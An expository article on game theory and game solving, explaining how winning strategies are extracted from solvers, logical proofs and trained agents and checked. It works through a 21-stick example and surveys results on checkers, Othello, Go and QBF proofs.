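# Extracting and checking winning strategies from game solvers, planners and trained agents

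## What a winning strategy is and what it means to check one

A winning strategy in a two-player game is a rule for choosing moves that wins whatever the opponent does. Mathematicians have studied such rules since the early twentieth century, and researchers have used computers to find them for games as large as Connect Four. Other programs, especially trained neural networks, play very well, but nobody can state their strategy or prove that it wins. Extracting a strategy means writing it down explicitly enough for someone else to follow, and checking it means establishing that it wins against every opponent, including those it has never been tested against.

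Strong play is easy to mistake for a winning strategy. In 1962 a checkers program by Arthur Samuel, an early machine learning researcher, beat a self-proclaimed master. *Solving the Game of Checkers* (Schaeffer and Lake, 1996) notes that this win went down in history as the solution of the game. *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (Allis, 1994) points out that this belief rested on a single game. Schaeffer and Lake distinguish three senses of "solved". Samuel had solved checkers publicly, and the program Chinook had solved it practically by becoming the best player in the world. Solving it provably meant accounting for about 5 × 10^20 positions, which Schaeffer's team finished only in 2007.

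### Games, positions and strategies

The theory applies to finite two-player zero-sum games of perfect information, without dice or other chance moves. Zero-sum means that one player's gain is the other's loss, and perfect information means that both players see everything. A position is everything that affects the rest of the game: the arrangement of the pieces, whose turn it is, and any other facts the rules depend on, such as castling rights in chess.

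A strategy gives its player a legal move in every position that the player can reach while following it. It can omit positions that the player's own moves rule out. A winning strategy can be drawn as a solution tree, which needs only one branch wherever the winner moves but a branch for every legal move wherever the opponent moves. Every path in the tree ends in a win.

### Zermelo's theorem

In 1913 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo asked whether one could define a winning position in chess objectively, without referring to an imagined perfect player. Zermelo's theorem, as textbooks now state it, is that in any game of this class either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated the original paper and found that most modern accounts misdescribe it. Zermelo did not reason backwards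 from the end of the game, although many authors claim he did, and he was mainly interested in how long a forced win can take.

Zermelo argued that White never needs more moves to force a win than the game has positions. If White needed longer, some position would occur twice, and White could have played the move he chose the second time when the position first occurred. Dénes Kőnig objected that this assumes Black would also behave the same way both times. László Kalmár filled this gap in 1928/29. He also stated clearly, as Zermelo's paper does not, that every position is a win for one player, a win for the other, or a draw, and that a player who can force a win can do so with moves that depend only on the current position.

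Kalmár's description of the positions from which a player, say A, can win also gives a procedure for finding them in a finite game. The set starts with the finished games that A has won. Each step adds every position where A is to move and at least one move leads into the set, and every unfinished position where B is to move and all legal moves lead into the set. The procedure ends when no new position qualifies. For each added position where A is to move, a winning move is one that leads to a position added earlier. So for a game small enough to enumerate, calculating who wins also gives the winner's strategy. For chess, the theorem guarantees that an answer exists but does not identify it.

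### Knowing who wins without knowing how

Some proofs show which player can win without supplying the winning moves. The classic example is Hex, in which two players take turns colouring hexagons on a symmetric board, each trying to connect one pair of opposite sides. A full board always contains exactly one winning connection, so draws cannot occur and one player must have a winning strategy. John Nash observed that this cannot be the second player. If it were, the first player could colour any hexagon and then follow the second player's strategy, since an extra hexagon never hurts. Both players would then have winning strategies, which is impossible. The first player must therefore have the winning strategy. Mathematicians call this argument strategy stealing.

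A similar argument works for Chomp. Two players take turns biting a rectangular chocolate bar. Each bite removes a chosen square and everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to eat the poisoned square in the top left corner loses. Suppose the first player bites off only the bottom right square. Either this wins, or the second player has a winning reply. But any reply also removes the bottom right square, so the first player could have opened with that bite instead. In both cases, the first player has a winning opening.

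*Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026) notes that the argument "certifies no winning move" and treats computation as the only known way to find one. It computes that a bar of 10 rows and 42 columns has exactly three winning bites: row 5, column 36; row 7, column 30; and row 8, column 26. Some shapes are easier to analyze. On a square bar, as *Structural Results for 4 x n Chomp* (2026) explains, the first player wins by biting at row 2, column 2, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then answering each bite in one with the same bite in the other. For bars of three rows, *Unique Winning Opening Move in Three-Row Chomp* (2026) proves that exactly one opening wins. The proof assistant Lean 4, which checks formal proofs step by step, has confirmed the proof.

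*Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) gives strong reason to doubt that a strategy-stealing argument can, in general, be used to find a winning move efficiently. The paper defines two families of games in which strategy stealing applies, one modelled on Hex and one on Chomp, and proves that finding a winning first move is PSPACE-hard in both. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and computer scientists expect no efficient method for such problems. The result applies to each family as a whole, and individual games can be easy, particularly where symmetry makes all first moves equivalent.

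Allis sorts these states of knowledge into three levels, and credits the first two names to Paul Colley and the third to Donald Michie. A game is ultra-weakly solved when someone has proved the value of the starting position, as Nash did for Hex. It is weakly solved when someone has also found a strategy for each player that achieves at least this value from the start, and strongly solved when the strategies cover every legal position. A weak solution of tic-tac-toe may only draw against an opponent who has blundered into a lost position, whereas a strong solution must win. Allis also requires that the strategy run on reasonable resources, typically a good computer and a few minutes a move. Without that condition, chess would already count as weakly solved, because searching the whole game tree is a definite strategy.

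The usual route to a strong solution is retrograde analysis, which *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes as propagating values backwards from the final positions into a database. The storage required grows quickly. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly solved*, tried to list every reachable position of 6 × 6 Othello but ran out of storage after more than 4 × 10^12 positions. Takizawa proposes a level between weak and strong solutions, covering only positions that can arise while at least one player plays optimally, and computed such a solution for the same board. Someone who only wants to win from the start needs just a weak solution, which already contains the winning strategy.

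### The local test for optimal play

A strategy for a long game can make thousands of choices, and one would like to check them one at a time. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, states the condition as an equation:

−v(T(s, σ(s))) = v(s) for every position s.

Here s is a position in which the strategy's player is to move, σ(s) is the move the strategy σ chooses there, and T(s, σ(s)) is the resulting position. The function v gives a position's value under perfect play for the player about to move: +1 for a forced win, 0 for a draw, and −1 for a forced loss. After the move it is the opponent's turn, so the minus sign converts the new position's value from the opponent's point of view to the player's.

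The test works because of how Takizawa defines value. The rules fix the value of a finished game, and the value of any other position is the largest −v over all legal moves, where v is the value of the position after the move. The left side of the equation therefore can't exceed the right, and it is smaller exactly when a better legal move was available.

To show that a strategy wins from the start, one need only test the positions that can arise while its player follows it. The values used in the test must be correct, since a faulty table of values can approve a faulty move. The strategy must also make progress, because in a game where positions can recur, a player may keep a won position forever without winning. Garrido Merchán had a language model write the weights of neural networks directly, without training, and tested one of them on the chess endgame of king and queen against king.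 The network never gave stalemate or lost its queen when it could avoid doing so, so it kept its theoretical win. Yet it mated in only 9.13 per cent of 3,000 games against an opponent who always chose the most troublesome reply. The other games reached a move limit set at three times the length of the longest win the endgame requires. For games where positions can recur, he therefore adds a stricter test, that each move must reduce the distance to mate.

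### A complete example with 21 sticks

Twenty-one sticks lie in a row. Two players alternately take one or two, and whoever takes the last stick wins. Kalmár's recipe determines which player can force a win. A player to move with no sticks left has lost, because the opponent took the last one. With one or two sticks left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With three left, either move leaves one or two, so the player to move loses. With four or five left, the player to move can leave three and win. The pattern repeats, so the multiples of three are lost positions for the player to move. Since 21 is one of these, the second player wins by always leaving a multiple of three.

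Written as a solution tree, this strategy starts with the first player's two options, which leave 20 or 19 sticks. The tree gives the second player one reply to each, taking two sticks from 20 or one from 19, so 18 remain either way. The first player chooses between two options seven times in all, at 21, 18, 15, 12, 9, 6 and 3 sticks, so the tree has 2^7 = 128 lines of play. Anyone who knows the rules can check the strategy by following every line and confirming that the second player always takes the last stick.

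The tree contains 254 places where the second player moves, but many of them show the same number of sticks. Merging them gives a table with 14 entries:

| Sticks left | 20 | 19 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The local test now takes 14 small calculations. At 20 sticks, the table's move is to take two, which leaves 18. The value of 18 to the player about to move is −1, and its negative, +1, equals the value of 20. Every stick taken brings the end closer, so progress needs no separate test. The table has no entries for multiples of three because a second player who follows it never faces one.

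The whole table reduces to one rule, which is to divide the number of sticks by three and take the remainder. The proof is by induction. The game starts with a multiple of three in front of the first player. Suppose he faces 3k sticks, with k at least 1, and takes a, which is 1 or 2. The remainder on division by three is then 3 − a, which is also 1 or 2, so the second player can legally take it. This leaves 3(k − 1) sticks, again a multiple of three. The first player can never take the last stick, because he always faces at least three and can take at most two. The second player takes it in the seventh exchange. The rule and its proof are the same for any starting multiple of three, whereas with 300 sticks the tree would have 2^100 lines and the table 200 entries.

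### One wrong entry

If one entry is changed so that the second player takes one stick from 20 instead of two, 13 of the table's 14 entries (93 per cent) are still correct, but the first player can now win. The first player opens by taking one stick, the second player follows the table and leaves 19, and the first player takes one more. The second player now faces 18, a lost position, and the first player wins by leaving a multiple of three from then on. A single error in any other entry also lets the first player win, except in the last entry, where one stick is left and there is only one legal move. The first player can reach the faulty entry because the correct entries before it always leave a multiple of three, from which taking one stick or two leads to either of the next two entries.

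Against weaker opposition the damage may hardly show. Suppose that the first player takes one or two sticks at random with equal probability, and that the second player takes one stick whenever the table has no entry. The chance of winning then depends heavily on where the error lies:

| Entry changed | Correct entries | Wins against random play | Wins against the best opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
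| None | 14 of 14 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 sticks | 13 of 14 | 99.6% | 0% |
| 10 sticks | 13 of 14 | 93.8% | 0% |
| 2 sticks | 13 of 14 | 50% | 0% |

With the error at 20, the random player wins only by making eight correct moves in a row, which happens on average once in 256 games. A tester who watched 100 such games would have about a two in three chance of seeing no loss.

A win rate depends on the opponents in the test as well as on the strategy. Garrido Merchán's results for Connect Four on the standard board show the same pattern as the second row of the table. His network won 99.5 to 99.8 per cent of its games against random play but lost all 800 games against a program that searched four moves ahead, counting both sides' moves. That program is a weak opponent by the standards of a solved game.

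Fidelity is the share of positions in which an extracted strategy chooses the same move as its teacher, the trained model that it imitates. If the teacher is the correct table, all three faulty tables have a fidelity of 93 per cent, although one of them wins twice as often as another against random play. A strategy can also disagree with its teacher and still win, for example by opening with a different bite on the 10 × 42 Chomp bar. A strategy with perfect fidelity to a flawed teacher reproduces the teacher's flaws. A proof that a strategy wins depends on neither fidelity nor win rate, because it accounts for every reply that the rules allow.

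### Which sources deliver a proof

A strategy can come from a search, a logical proof, a planner or a trained network, and these sources differ in what they provide with it. A game solver that runs its search to the end has covered every legal reply to the winner's moves, so it has a proof when it finishes, but it does not necessarily output that proof. Takizawa distinguishes the solution artifact, a stored table that returns values and best moves, from the proof certificate, the additional information that lets a third party verify the table. A search that stops at a fixed depth and estimates the remaining positions proves nothing about them.

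A logical proof that constructs a reply to each opposing move provides a strategy and guarantees that it works, while a strategy-stealing proof shows that a strategy exists without providing it. Planners and controller-synthesis tools, which build a strategy from a formal description of the game and a goal, can also guarantee that the strategy works if they plan for every opposing move and the description matches the real rules. A planner that considers only likely or sampled replies can't guarantee this.

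Training an agent produces a strategy but no proof that it wins. In *Synthesizing Understandable Strategies*, Backeman trained an agent on this same game of 21 sticks by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by playing and collecting rewards. The result was a table of expected rewards. With seven sticks left, for instance, the table gives 0.90 for taking one and −0.90 for taking two. Choosing the move with the higher expected reward is correct in all 14 positions that the second player needs. The training doesn't guarantee this, so confirming it requires comparing the table with the rule. That takes a minute for 14 positions, but it is impossible for a network that plays a large game whose perfect strategy nobody knows.

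## Taking the strategy from a game solver's search

A game solver proves a win by building an AND-OR tree. Positions where the prospective winner moves are OR-nodes, and positions where the opponent moves are AND-nodes. The solver labels finished games and passes the labels up the tree by Kalmár's rule, which counts an OR-node as won once one of the positions directly below it is won, and an AND-node as won once all of them are. The proof is complete when the starting position is labelled as won.

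Like Nash's proof about Hex, a solver written only to find a position's value shows who wins but not how. Each step of its search passes a result up to the position above and discards the move that produced it. A programmer who wants the strategy can have the solver save the winning moves as it finds them.

### Extraction step by step

The procedure follows the definition of a solution tree:

1. Begin at the starting position, which the search has proved won.
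2. Where the winner is to move, record one move that the search proved to win, and continue from the resulting position. Ignore all other moves, including other winning ones.
3. Where the opponent is to move, list every legal move and continue from each resulting position.
4. Where the game is over, confirm that the winner has won.

The extraction should take the opponent's moves from the rules of the game, not from the solver's records. Then, if the search missed a reply, the extraction will reach a position with no entry, which reveals the omission.

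Suppose every position offers 10 moves and every game lasts 10 plies, where a ply is one move by one player. The full tree has 10^10 finished games. The solution tree has 10^5, because it keeps one move at each of the winner's five turns and all ten at each of the opponent's five. If the winner moves first, the strategy consists of 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 recorded moves. Extraction halves the exponent, but the solution tree still grows exponentially with the length of the game. For a game of 20 plies, it has 10^10 finished games.

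### What alpha-beta search has to store

Alpha-beta search, the standard method in chess and checkers programs, searches the game tree depth first and skips moves that cannot affect the result. It keeps track of two bounds, alpha and beta. Alpha is the result that the player to move can already secure, and beta is the most that the opponent will have to concede, given the opponent's alternatives higher up in the tree. Once a move's value reaches beta, the opponent has no reason to let the game reach that position, so the search skips the remaining moves there, which is called a cutoff.

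To extract a strategy, the solver must store the move that caused each cutoff on the winner's side. Where every move fell short of alpha, the side to move is the losing side, and the strategy needs no move for it. Some programs store a "best move" in such positions anyway, but it is unreliable because the search has shown only that every move falls short of alpha.

Proving an exact value takes two solution trees, one showing that the first player can get at least that value and one showing that the second player can keep the first from getting more. In the uniform game above, each tree has 10^5 leaves and the two trees share one leaf, so a search that always tried the best move first would visit 199,999 finished games.

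The extracted strategy also depends on what the search tests. A search that tests only whether a player can at least draw stops at the first drawing move, even if another move wins. Takizawa's semi-strong solutions need the best answer to every mistake by the opponent, so his search resets the bounds to their full range wherever the strategy's player must choose. With b moves per position, d plies and ideal move ordering, ordinary alpha-beta search visits on the order of b^(d/2) positions, while his version visits at most on the order of d·b^(d/2).

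### Proof-number search

Allis, van der Meulen and van den Herik published proof-number search in 1994. At each step, it searches the part of the tree where a proof or a refutation seems to need the least work. *Massively Parallel Proof-Number Search for Impartial Games and Beyond* (2025) describes it as one of the most successful game-solving algorithms, especially for games with many moves per position or very uneven trees.

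Each position has a proof number, which estimates how many unexamined positions must be shown to be won to prove that it is won, and a disproof number, which estimates how many must be shown not to be won to refute it. Both numbers start at 1. A proven win has proof number 0 and disproof number infinity, and a refuted position has the reverse. At an OR-node, the proof number is the smallest proof number among the positions directly below, since one win suffices, and the disproof number is the sum of their disproof numbers. At an AND-node, the proof number is the sum of the proof numbers directly below, and the disproof number is the smallest disproof number.

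Suppose the winner can choose between two moves, one that leaves the opponent three replies and one that leaves one forced reply. Before any of these replies is examined, the first move has proof number 3 and the second has proof number 1, so the search starts with the forced reply.

Once the proof is complete, the starting position, at least one child of every won OR-node, and every child of every won AND-node have proof number 0. To extract the strategy, a program only has to follow the positions with proof number 0.

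The original method keeps the whole tree in memory, which limits the size of the game. Ayumu Nagai's depth-first variant, df-pn, keeps the numbers in a table instead of storing the tree. When the table is full, new entries overwrite old ones, so the extraction may later need a position that is no longer there. The solver must then run again from that position, which takes time. The new search may find a different winning move, but this does no harm. Writing every proven position and its move to disk avoids the repeated search but uses more disk space.

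### Merged positions

Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, so solvers keep results in a transposition table with one entry per position. Merging repeated positions in the same way reduced 254 places to 14 entries in the game of 21 sticks.

Merging is safe only if the entry includes everything that affects the rest of the game. Most solvers store just the board and the side to move. Computer Go usually uses positional superko, a rule that forbids any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position. A capture can therefore be legal after one sequence of moves and illegal after another that reaches the same board, so a result stored on the first path may be wrong on the second. Researchers call this the graph-history interaction problem.

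Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, proved that a stored win carries over to a new path if three conditions hold. The new path must not contain any board that the winner creates in the proof. It must contain every earlier board that the proof used to rule out an opposing move as a repetition. And the winner must not have lost a stone on any point that the proof treats as secure territory. Boards that only the loser creates may have occurred on the new path, since banning their repetition only removes options from the loser. Their solver, Sanko, stores a short summary with each proof so that it can test these conditions without replaying the proof. On the 3 × 7 board, it needed 112 million search steps, compared with 664 billion when it could reuse results only after an identical set of earlier boards.

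A table indexed by the board alone can't hold the strategy when the right move depends on what happened earlier. In games where positions recur, combining moves from separate searches can lead play in a circle. Storing each position's distance to the win prevents this.

A strategy also holds only under the rules the solver used. An earlier solver, MIGOS, found that Black wins all 28 points on the 4 × 7 board under a simpler repetition rule. Kharma and Schintke found a margin of 12 points under positional superko. They replayed the optimal line the MIGOS team published and found that it fails after Black's 25th move, where White has a reply that holds Black to 3 points.

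### Leaves that the proof takes on trust

Large searches rarely continue to the end of the game. They stop at positions whose value is already known, often from an endgame database, which lists the results of perfect play for positions with few pieces. The proof and the extracted strategy then both depend on the database being right, and the strategy also needs the database, or some other rule of play, to finish the game.

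A solver can also stop searching when a theorem proves that the position is won. Sanko does this when a player's stones are permanently safe and surround enough territory. The theorem's strategy is to attack any opposing stone inside the territory and otherwise pass, so the extraction can attach these instructions to the leaf. The classic version of the theorem would have been unsound here. Kharma and Schintke give a position in which that version counts all nine points as Black's just after Black has passed. If White passes too, the game ends with the area level at 3–3, and White wins by the 4.5 points of compensation for moving second.

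### Checkers

Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that checkers is a draw under perfect play. Their result is a weak solution, which they describe as an explicit strategy that never loses with either colour.

Their endgame databases give the value of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer, compressed into 237 gigabytes. A program called the manager used proof-number search to build the top of the tree and choose which positions to examine. It passed these to solvers, which first ran an alpha-beta search with Chinook, usually for about 15 seconds. If that proved nothing, they ran df-pn for 100 seconds. At first, the manager treated any position with a high enough Chinook score as won and any with a low enough score as lost. It completed an outline of the proof on that assumption, then raised the threshold and repeated this until only proven results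 counted.

The team needed to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings, since the others were duplicates or irrelevant to the value. The proof that the opening move 09-13 leads to a draw has two parts. White can reply 22-17, which leads to a proven draw, so Black can't get more than a draw. The team also proved that each of White's six other replies gives Black at least a draw, and didn't need to find out whether Black can do better against them.

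The stored proof has about 10^7 positions. The manager had sent 15.1 million positions to the solvers, and pruning the unnecessary ones left a tree of 3.3 million. Saving every line down to the databases would have taken many tens of terabytes, so the team discarded the solvers' own searches. When a user reaches the end of a stored line, the program searches again for roughly two minutes to continue into the databases, so the strategy consists of both the stored positions and the program.

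The databases record whether each position is a win, loss or draw, but not how many moves remain. That is enough to hold a draw, because a player who always keeps a drawn position can't lose, and repetition is a draw. Converting a win is harder, since one ten-piece position takes 279 plies to win. If the opponent blunders, the proof tree may not show how to win.

The team checked its computations for consistency throughout, had some of them independently verified, and compared the main lines with human analysis by hand. They found no errors in the computer's results. They also argue that a single wrong value 40 plies from the start would almost certainly leave the game's overall result unchanged. This argument supports the value better than the strategy, because an opponent who can reach the wrong entry may be able to win from there even if the game really is a draw, as in the faulty stick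 tables.

### Othello

Takizawa (2023) announced in *Othello is Solved* that standard 8 × 8 Othello is also a draw. The game has an estimated 10^28 positions, about 20 million times as many as checkers. He enumerated 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares and selected 2,587 whose predicted values, if correct, would together prove the draw. To confirm these predictions, he worked down to positions with 36 empty squares and solved each with a modified version of Edax, a strong Othello program based on alpha-beta search. When a result contradicted the prediction, he added it to the data and calculated which further positions the proof needed. He solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, and Edax reported searching 1.5 × 10^18 positions in total.

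Takizawa's program for playing the strategy uses the table of results while more than 36 squares are empty, then uses Edax to search to the end. Some positions near the 36-square boundary take a great deal of computation, which matters because Allis requires a strategy to run on reasonable resources. Takizawa calls the achievement "just above the criteria for weakly solving". The program never loses if the proof is correct, but he does not guarantee that it will take advantage of an opponent's blunder.

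The claim has had some outside scrutiny. In *Othello is solved (weakly)*, a thread on a computer chess forum, the user abulmo2 (2023), who appears to be Edax's author, read the modified code and approved the changes. In March 2024 the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan published an explanatory article, *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか* (2024), which notes that the paper had been neither peer reviewed nor replicated at that time. Takizawa published his code and raw outputs, so others could in principle replicate the result. Without a replication, the draw rests on a single team's computation, so it is probably right but seems less secure than the result for checkers.

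### Solvers guided by neural networks

A large part of Takizawa's computation went into positions where one side was clearly ahead. A proof can't skip these, because it must cover the opponent's bad moves as well as the good ones. Neural networks trained by self-play have difficulty with such positions because their training data consists mostly of sensible ones. Wu, Guei and colleagues addressed this problem in *Game Solving with Online Fine-Tuning* (2023) by continuing to train the network while the solver was running.

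One solver was used on 7 × 7 killall-Go, in which Black places two stones on the first move and must capture every white stone, while White wins by keeping a single group alive. Many Go experts believe that White wins, but there was no proof. The solver uses a proof cost network, which estimates on a logarithmic scale how many positions the search must examine to solve a position. An ordinary network estimates only the chance of winning, so it doesn't distinguish between a win that is easy to prove and one that takes a billion positions.

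A manager program stores the top of the search tree. When the network predicts that a position will take little computation to solve, the manager sends it to a worker. If the network predicts too much computation, the manager expands the tree further. A trainer program receives the positions the manager is currently processing, plays practice games from them, and produces a new version of the network about every two minutes. It doesn't matter if the network loses what it learned about parts of the game that are already solved, since the manager has stored those results.

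Wu and colleagues tested the system on 16 openings of three moves each, using nine graphics cards with and without the trainer:

| | Fixed network | Network trained during the search |
|---|---|---|
| Positions visited, all 16 openings | 62.1 billion | 13.5 billion (21.69%) |
| Total time | 284 hours | 67 hours (23.54%) |
| Opening with the largest speed-up | 39.5 hours | 6.2 hours |

The three easiest openings took slightly longer with the trainer, which had little time to improve the network and occupied a card that the workers would otherwise have used.

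In one position from the opening most affected by poor estimates, the original network gave one white move a probability of 0.416 and another 0.133. The solver with the fixed network searched 1.63 billion positions there, 91 per cent of them under the first move. The solver that updated its network soon found that the second move was easier to prove and finished after 136 million positions. Both completed the proof, with different winning moves. Updating the network for only part of the system could be slower than not updating it at all. One opening took 18,771 seconds with the fixed network, 54,360 with updates for the workers alone, and 3,336 with updates for both the manager and the workers.

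None of this can make a completed solution tree wrong, because the network only guides where the search looks next. The solver marks a position as won only when the rules or a proven theorem about the game establish it, or when the positions below it meet the AND-OR conditions. If the network misjudges the winner's moves, the solver wastes time on moves that fail or are hard to prove. The solver must refute every opponent move anyway, so misjudging those moves only makes the solver examine them in a poor order. Wu and colleagues' manager does provisionally mark a position as solved while a worker is processing it, so that it can assign other work, but it removes the mark when the result arrives.

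Sanko shows most simply how a learned model can guide a search without affecting its results. A small statistical model with 14 inputs, trained on the solver's own proofs, sets the starting proof and disproof numbers of new positions. In proof-number search, only 0 and infinity mark settled results, and Sanko keeps the model's numbers strictly between them, so the search reaches the same values whatever weights the model has. In tests on 64 positions, replacing the model with uniform starting numbers made the search 4.7 times as long.

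For the same reason, a solver can skip some of the winner's moves on a guess, but never the opponent's. If it skips the only winning move, the proof fails, and the solver must report "unknown" instead of a loss. This happened to Sanko on the 1 × 12 board. Sanko normally skips moves that fill the player's own eye (an enclosed space that helps keep stones alive), and without them it could not prove the result for either side. The unrestricted search found a win for Black in which move 31 fills Black's own eye.

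Letting a learned model guide a complete search is the main way to combine learning with a guarantee. The guarantee holds only if the search finishes, and a bad enough network can make the search too slow to finish in the time available. The guarantee also depends on the rest of the program being correct, including how it implements the rules and merges positions.

### Later work on Go

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) returned to the published solution trees in *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving*, when the full 7 × 7 killall-Go game was still unsolved. A relevance zone is the part of the board on which a proof depends. Moves elsewhere do not affect the result, so the solver can skip them and reuse the proof wherever the same pattern occurs inside the zone. Extracting the strategy also requires the zones, because the tree has no branches for the skipped moves.

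Finding the smallest solution is computationally intractable, so Lin and colleagues solved each position repeatedly, each time barring the proof from using one more point of the previous zone. Over 10,000 positions, this reduced the average zone from 26.5 points to 22.8, or 85.95 per cent of its original size.

Kharma and Schintke's solver, Sanko, solved the full 5 × 5 Go board under positional superko in 16 minutes with six threads. The previous solver took 5.25 hours with six processes on a slower machine. They also found the first superko values for 23 other boards. To measure the effect of a corrupted table, they deliberately made the solver accept wrong proofs. None of the 62,260 faults that imitated accidental matches between table entries changed a result, but one of the 28,623 proofs with the winner reversed did. These tests checked the value of the solved position, so a strategy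 read from the same table could still contain the wrong entries.

Kharma and Schintke released the solver's source code and the exact command for every run, so others can repeat the computation. They did not produce certificates that a separate program could check. Under superko, a certificate would have to record how each proof depends on the earlier moves, which they regard as an open problem.

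## Taking the strategy from a logical proof

Proof-number search and alpha-beta search work through the positions of a particular game. Another approach is to write the game as a logical formula and give it to a general-purpose solver. If the solver outputs a proof, a separate program can convert the proof into a strategy.

The standard language for expressing a game in logic is quantified Boolean formulas (QBF). An ordinary Boolean formula combines true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". A QBF also attaches a quantifier to each variable, either "there is" (∃) or "for all" (∀). The claim that the first player can win a game with a fixed maximum length then has the form "there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a second move such that, for every reply, and so on, the first player has won".

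### Writing a game as a formula

If every position offers 10 moves, four variables can encode each move, since they have 16 combinations. A game of 10 plies then needs 40 variables for its moves and some more to describe the positions, whereas the full game tree has 10^10 finished games. The sequence of quantified variables is called the prefix. The rest of the formula, called the matrix, contains the rules and the winning condition. Most solvers take the matrix as a list of clauses that must all be true. A clause is an "or" of literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation. Translating the rules into clauses adds helper variables at the end of the prefix.

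Six of the 16 combinations do not correspond to any move. The matrix has to forbid them to the player who is trying to win and count them as a loss for the opponent, who could otherwise make the formula false by choosing one. A mistake here changes the game being solved. Checking the proof will not reveal the mistake, because the proof can be correct for the wrong formula, but playing against the extracted strategy might. If the formula is false, the first player cannot force a win within the move limit, but a longer win may exist.

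*Quantified Boolean Formulas* (Beyersdorff, Janota and colleagues, 2021) explains that any QBF can be read as a game. Two players set the variables in the order of the prefix. The existential player sets the ∃ variables and tries to make the matrix true, while the universal player sets the ∀ variables and tries to make it false. Exactly one of them has a winning strategy. The existential player's strategy consists of Skolem functions, which calculate each ∃ variable from the ∀ variables to its left. The universal player's strategy consists of Herbrand functions, which calculate each ∀ variable from the ∃ variables to its left.

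### A case with two variables

The last exchange of the game of 21 sticks gives a very small example. Three sticks are left, and the first player takes one or two. Let u be true if he takes two, and let e be true if the second player then takes two. The second player gets the last stick only if exactly one of them takes two:

∀u ∃e (u ∨ e) ∧ (¬u ∨ ¬e)

Here ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The first clause fails if both players take one stick, and the second fails if both take two. The formula is true, and the only winning strategy is the Skolem function e = ¬u, which means taking three minus the opponent's number.

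With the quantifiers swapped, the formula is ∃e ∀u (u ∨ e) ∧ (¬u ∨ ¬e). The existential player now has to choose e before seeing u. This formula is false, and the universal player wins with the Herbrand function u = e, which copies the existential player's choice.

Substituting the functions removes one player's choices and leaves an ordinary Boolean formula. With e = ¬u, the matrix becomes (u ∨ ¬u) ∧ (¬u ∨ u), and a satisfiability (SAT) solver can confirm that no value of u makes it false. With u = e, it becomes e ∧ ¬e, and the solver confirms that no value of e makes it true. A single SAT call checks the strategy against every possible line of play.

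The checker must also confirm that each function uses only variables to its left. The function e = ¬u also passes the substitution test for the swapped formula, which is false, because the test does not detect that the function depends on a move the opponent has not yet made. Checking a strategy is still much easier in theory than finding one. Deciding whether a QBF is true is PSPACE-complete, whereas any set of Skolem functions that fails has a short refutation, a single line of play on which it loses.

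### Q-resolution

Many QBF solvers search through the players' choices and learn new clauses from failed attempts. Their proofs use Q-resolution, which has two rules:

- Resolution combines a clause containing an ∃ variable p with a clause containing ¬p. The new clause contains all the other literals of both.
- Universal reduction deletes a universal literal from a clause if every existential literal in the clause stands to its left in the prefix.

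The second rule is sound because the universal player can wait until the other literals are set, then make the deleted literal false. A derivation of the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy, proves that the formula is false. For the swapped stick formula, reduction turns (u ∨ e) into (e) and (¬u ∨ ¬e) into (¬e), and resolving these gives the empty clause. For true formulas, a mirror-image calculus works on "ands" of literals instead of clauses, and the extraction methods below carry over to it.

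### Playing along the proof

Goultiaeva, Van Gelder and Bacchus, in *A Uniform Approach for Generating Proofs and Strategies* (2011), showed how to compute the winner's moves directly from such a proof. For a false formula, play proceeds as follows:

1. When the existential player sets a variable, put its value into the proof. Drop the clauses that have become true, delete the literals that have become false, and simplify the affected steps. The result still proves that the remaining formula is false.
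2. When the universal player has to set a variable, it is the leftmost one remaining. Reduction can therefore delete its literal only from a clause with no existential literals left, at the very end of the proof. Set the variable so that this literal is false. If the proof does not delete such a literal, either value will do.
3. Continue until all variables have values. At least one original clause is then false, so the universal player has won.

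In the swapped stick formula, suppose the existential player makes e true. The clause (u ∨ e) disappears and (¬u ∨ ¬e) shrinks to (¬u). Reduction then turns (¬u) into the empty clause. The universal player must therefore make ¬u false by making u true.

The winner must go through the remaining proof on every turn, so the time for a game is at most about the length of the proof multiplied by the number of turns. The winner also needs to keep the proof throughout the game. A user who wants a self-contained strategy can build this procedure into a circuit, but the circuit needs several gates for every literal in the proof at every level of the prefix, so it can be much larger than the proof.

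### Building the functions from the reduction steps

Balabanov and Jiang, in *Resolution Proofs and Skolem Functions in QBF Evaluation and Applications* (2011), found a method that goes through the proof only once. It creates a list of instructions for each universal variable:

1. Go through the proof from the original clauses to the empty clause, stopping at every universal reduction.
2. For each literal that the reduction deletes, add a line to its variable's list: if the clause that remains is false, set the variable so that the deleted literal is false.
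3. During play, follow the first line in the list whose condition holds. If no condition holds, choose either value.

The proof for the swapped stick formula has two reductions. Deleting u leaves (e), so the first line of the strategy is "if e is false, make u false". Deleting ¬u leaves (¬e), so the second line is "if e is true, make u true", and the two lines together give u = e.

This works for any line of play. If some reduction in the proof leaves a false clause, the lists make the literals that the first such reduction deleted false too, so the clause before it was also false. Every earlier step was valid for the values chosen in that play, because resolution is always valid and no earlier reduction left a false clause. A false clause derived by valid steps must come from a false original clause, so the universal player has won. If no reduction leaves a false clause, the same reasoning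 applies to the empty clause at the end of the proof.

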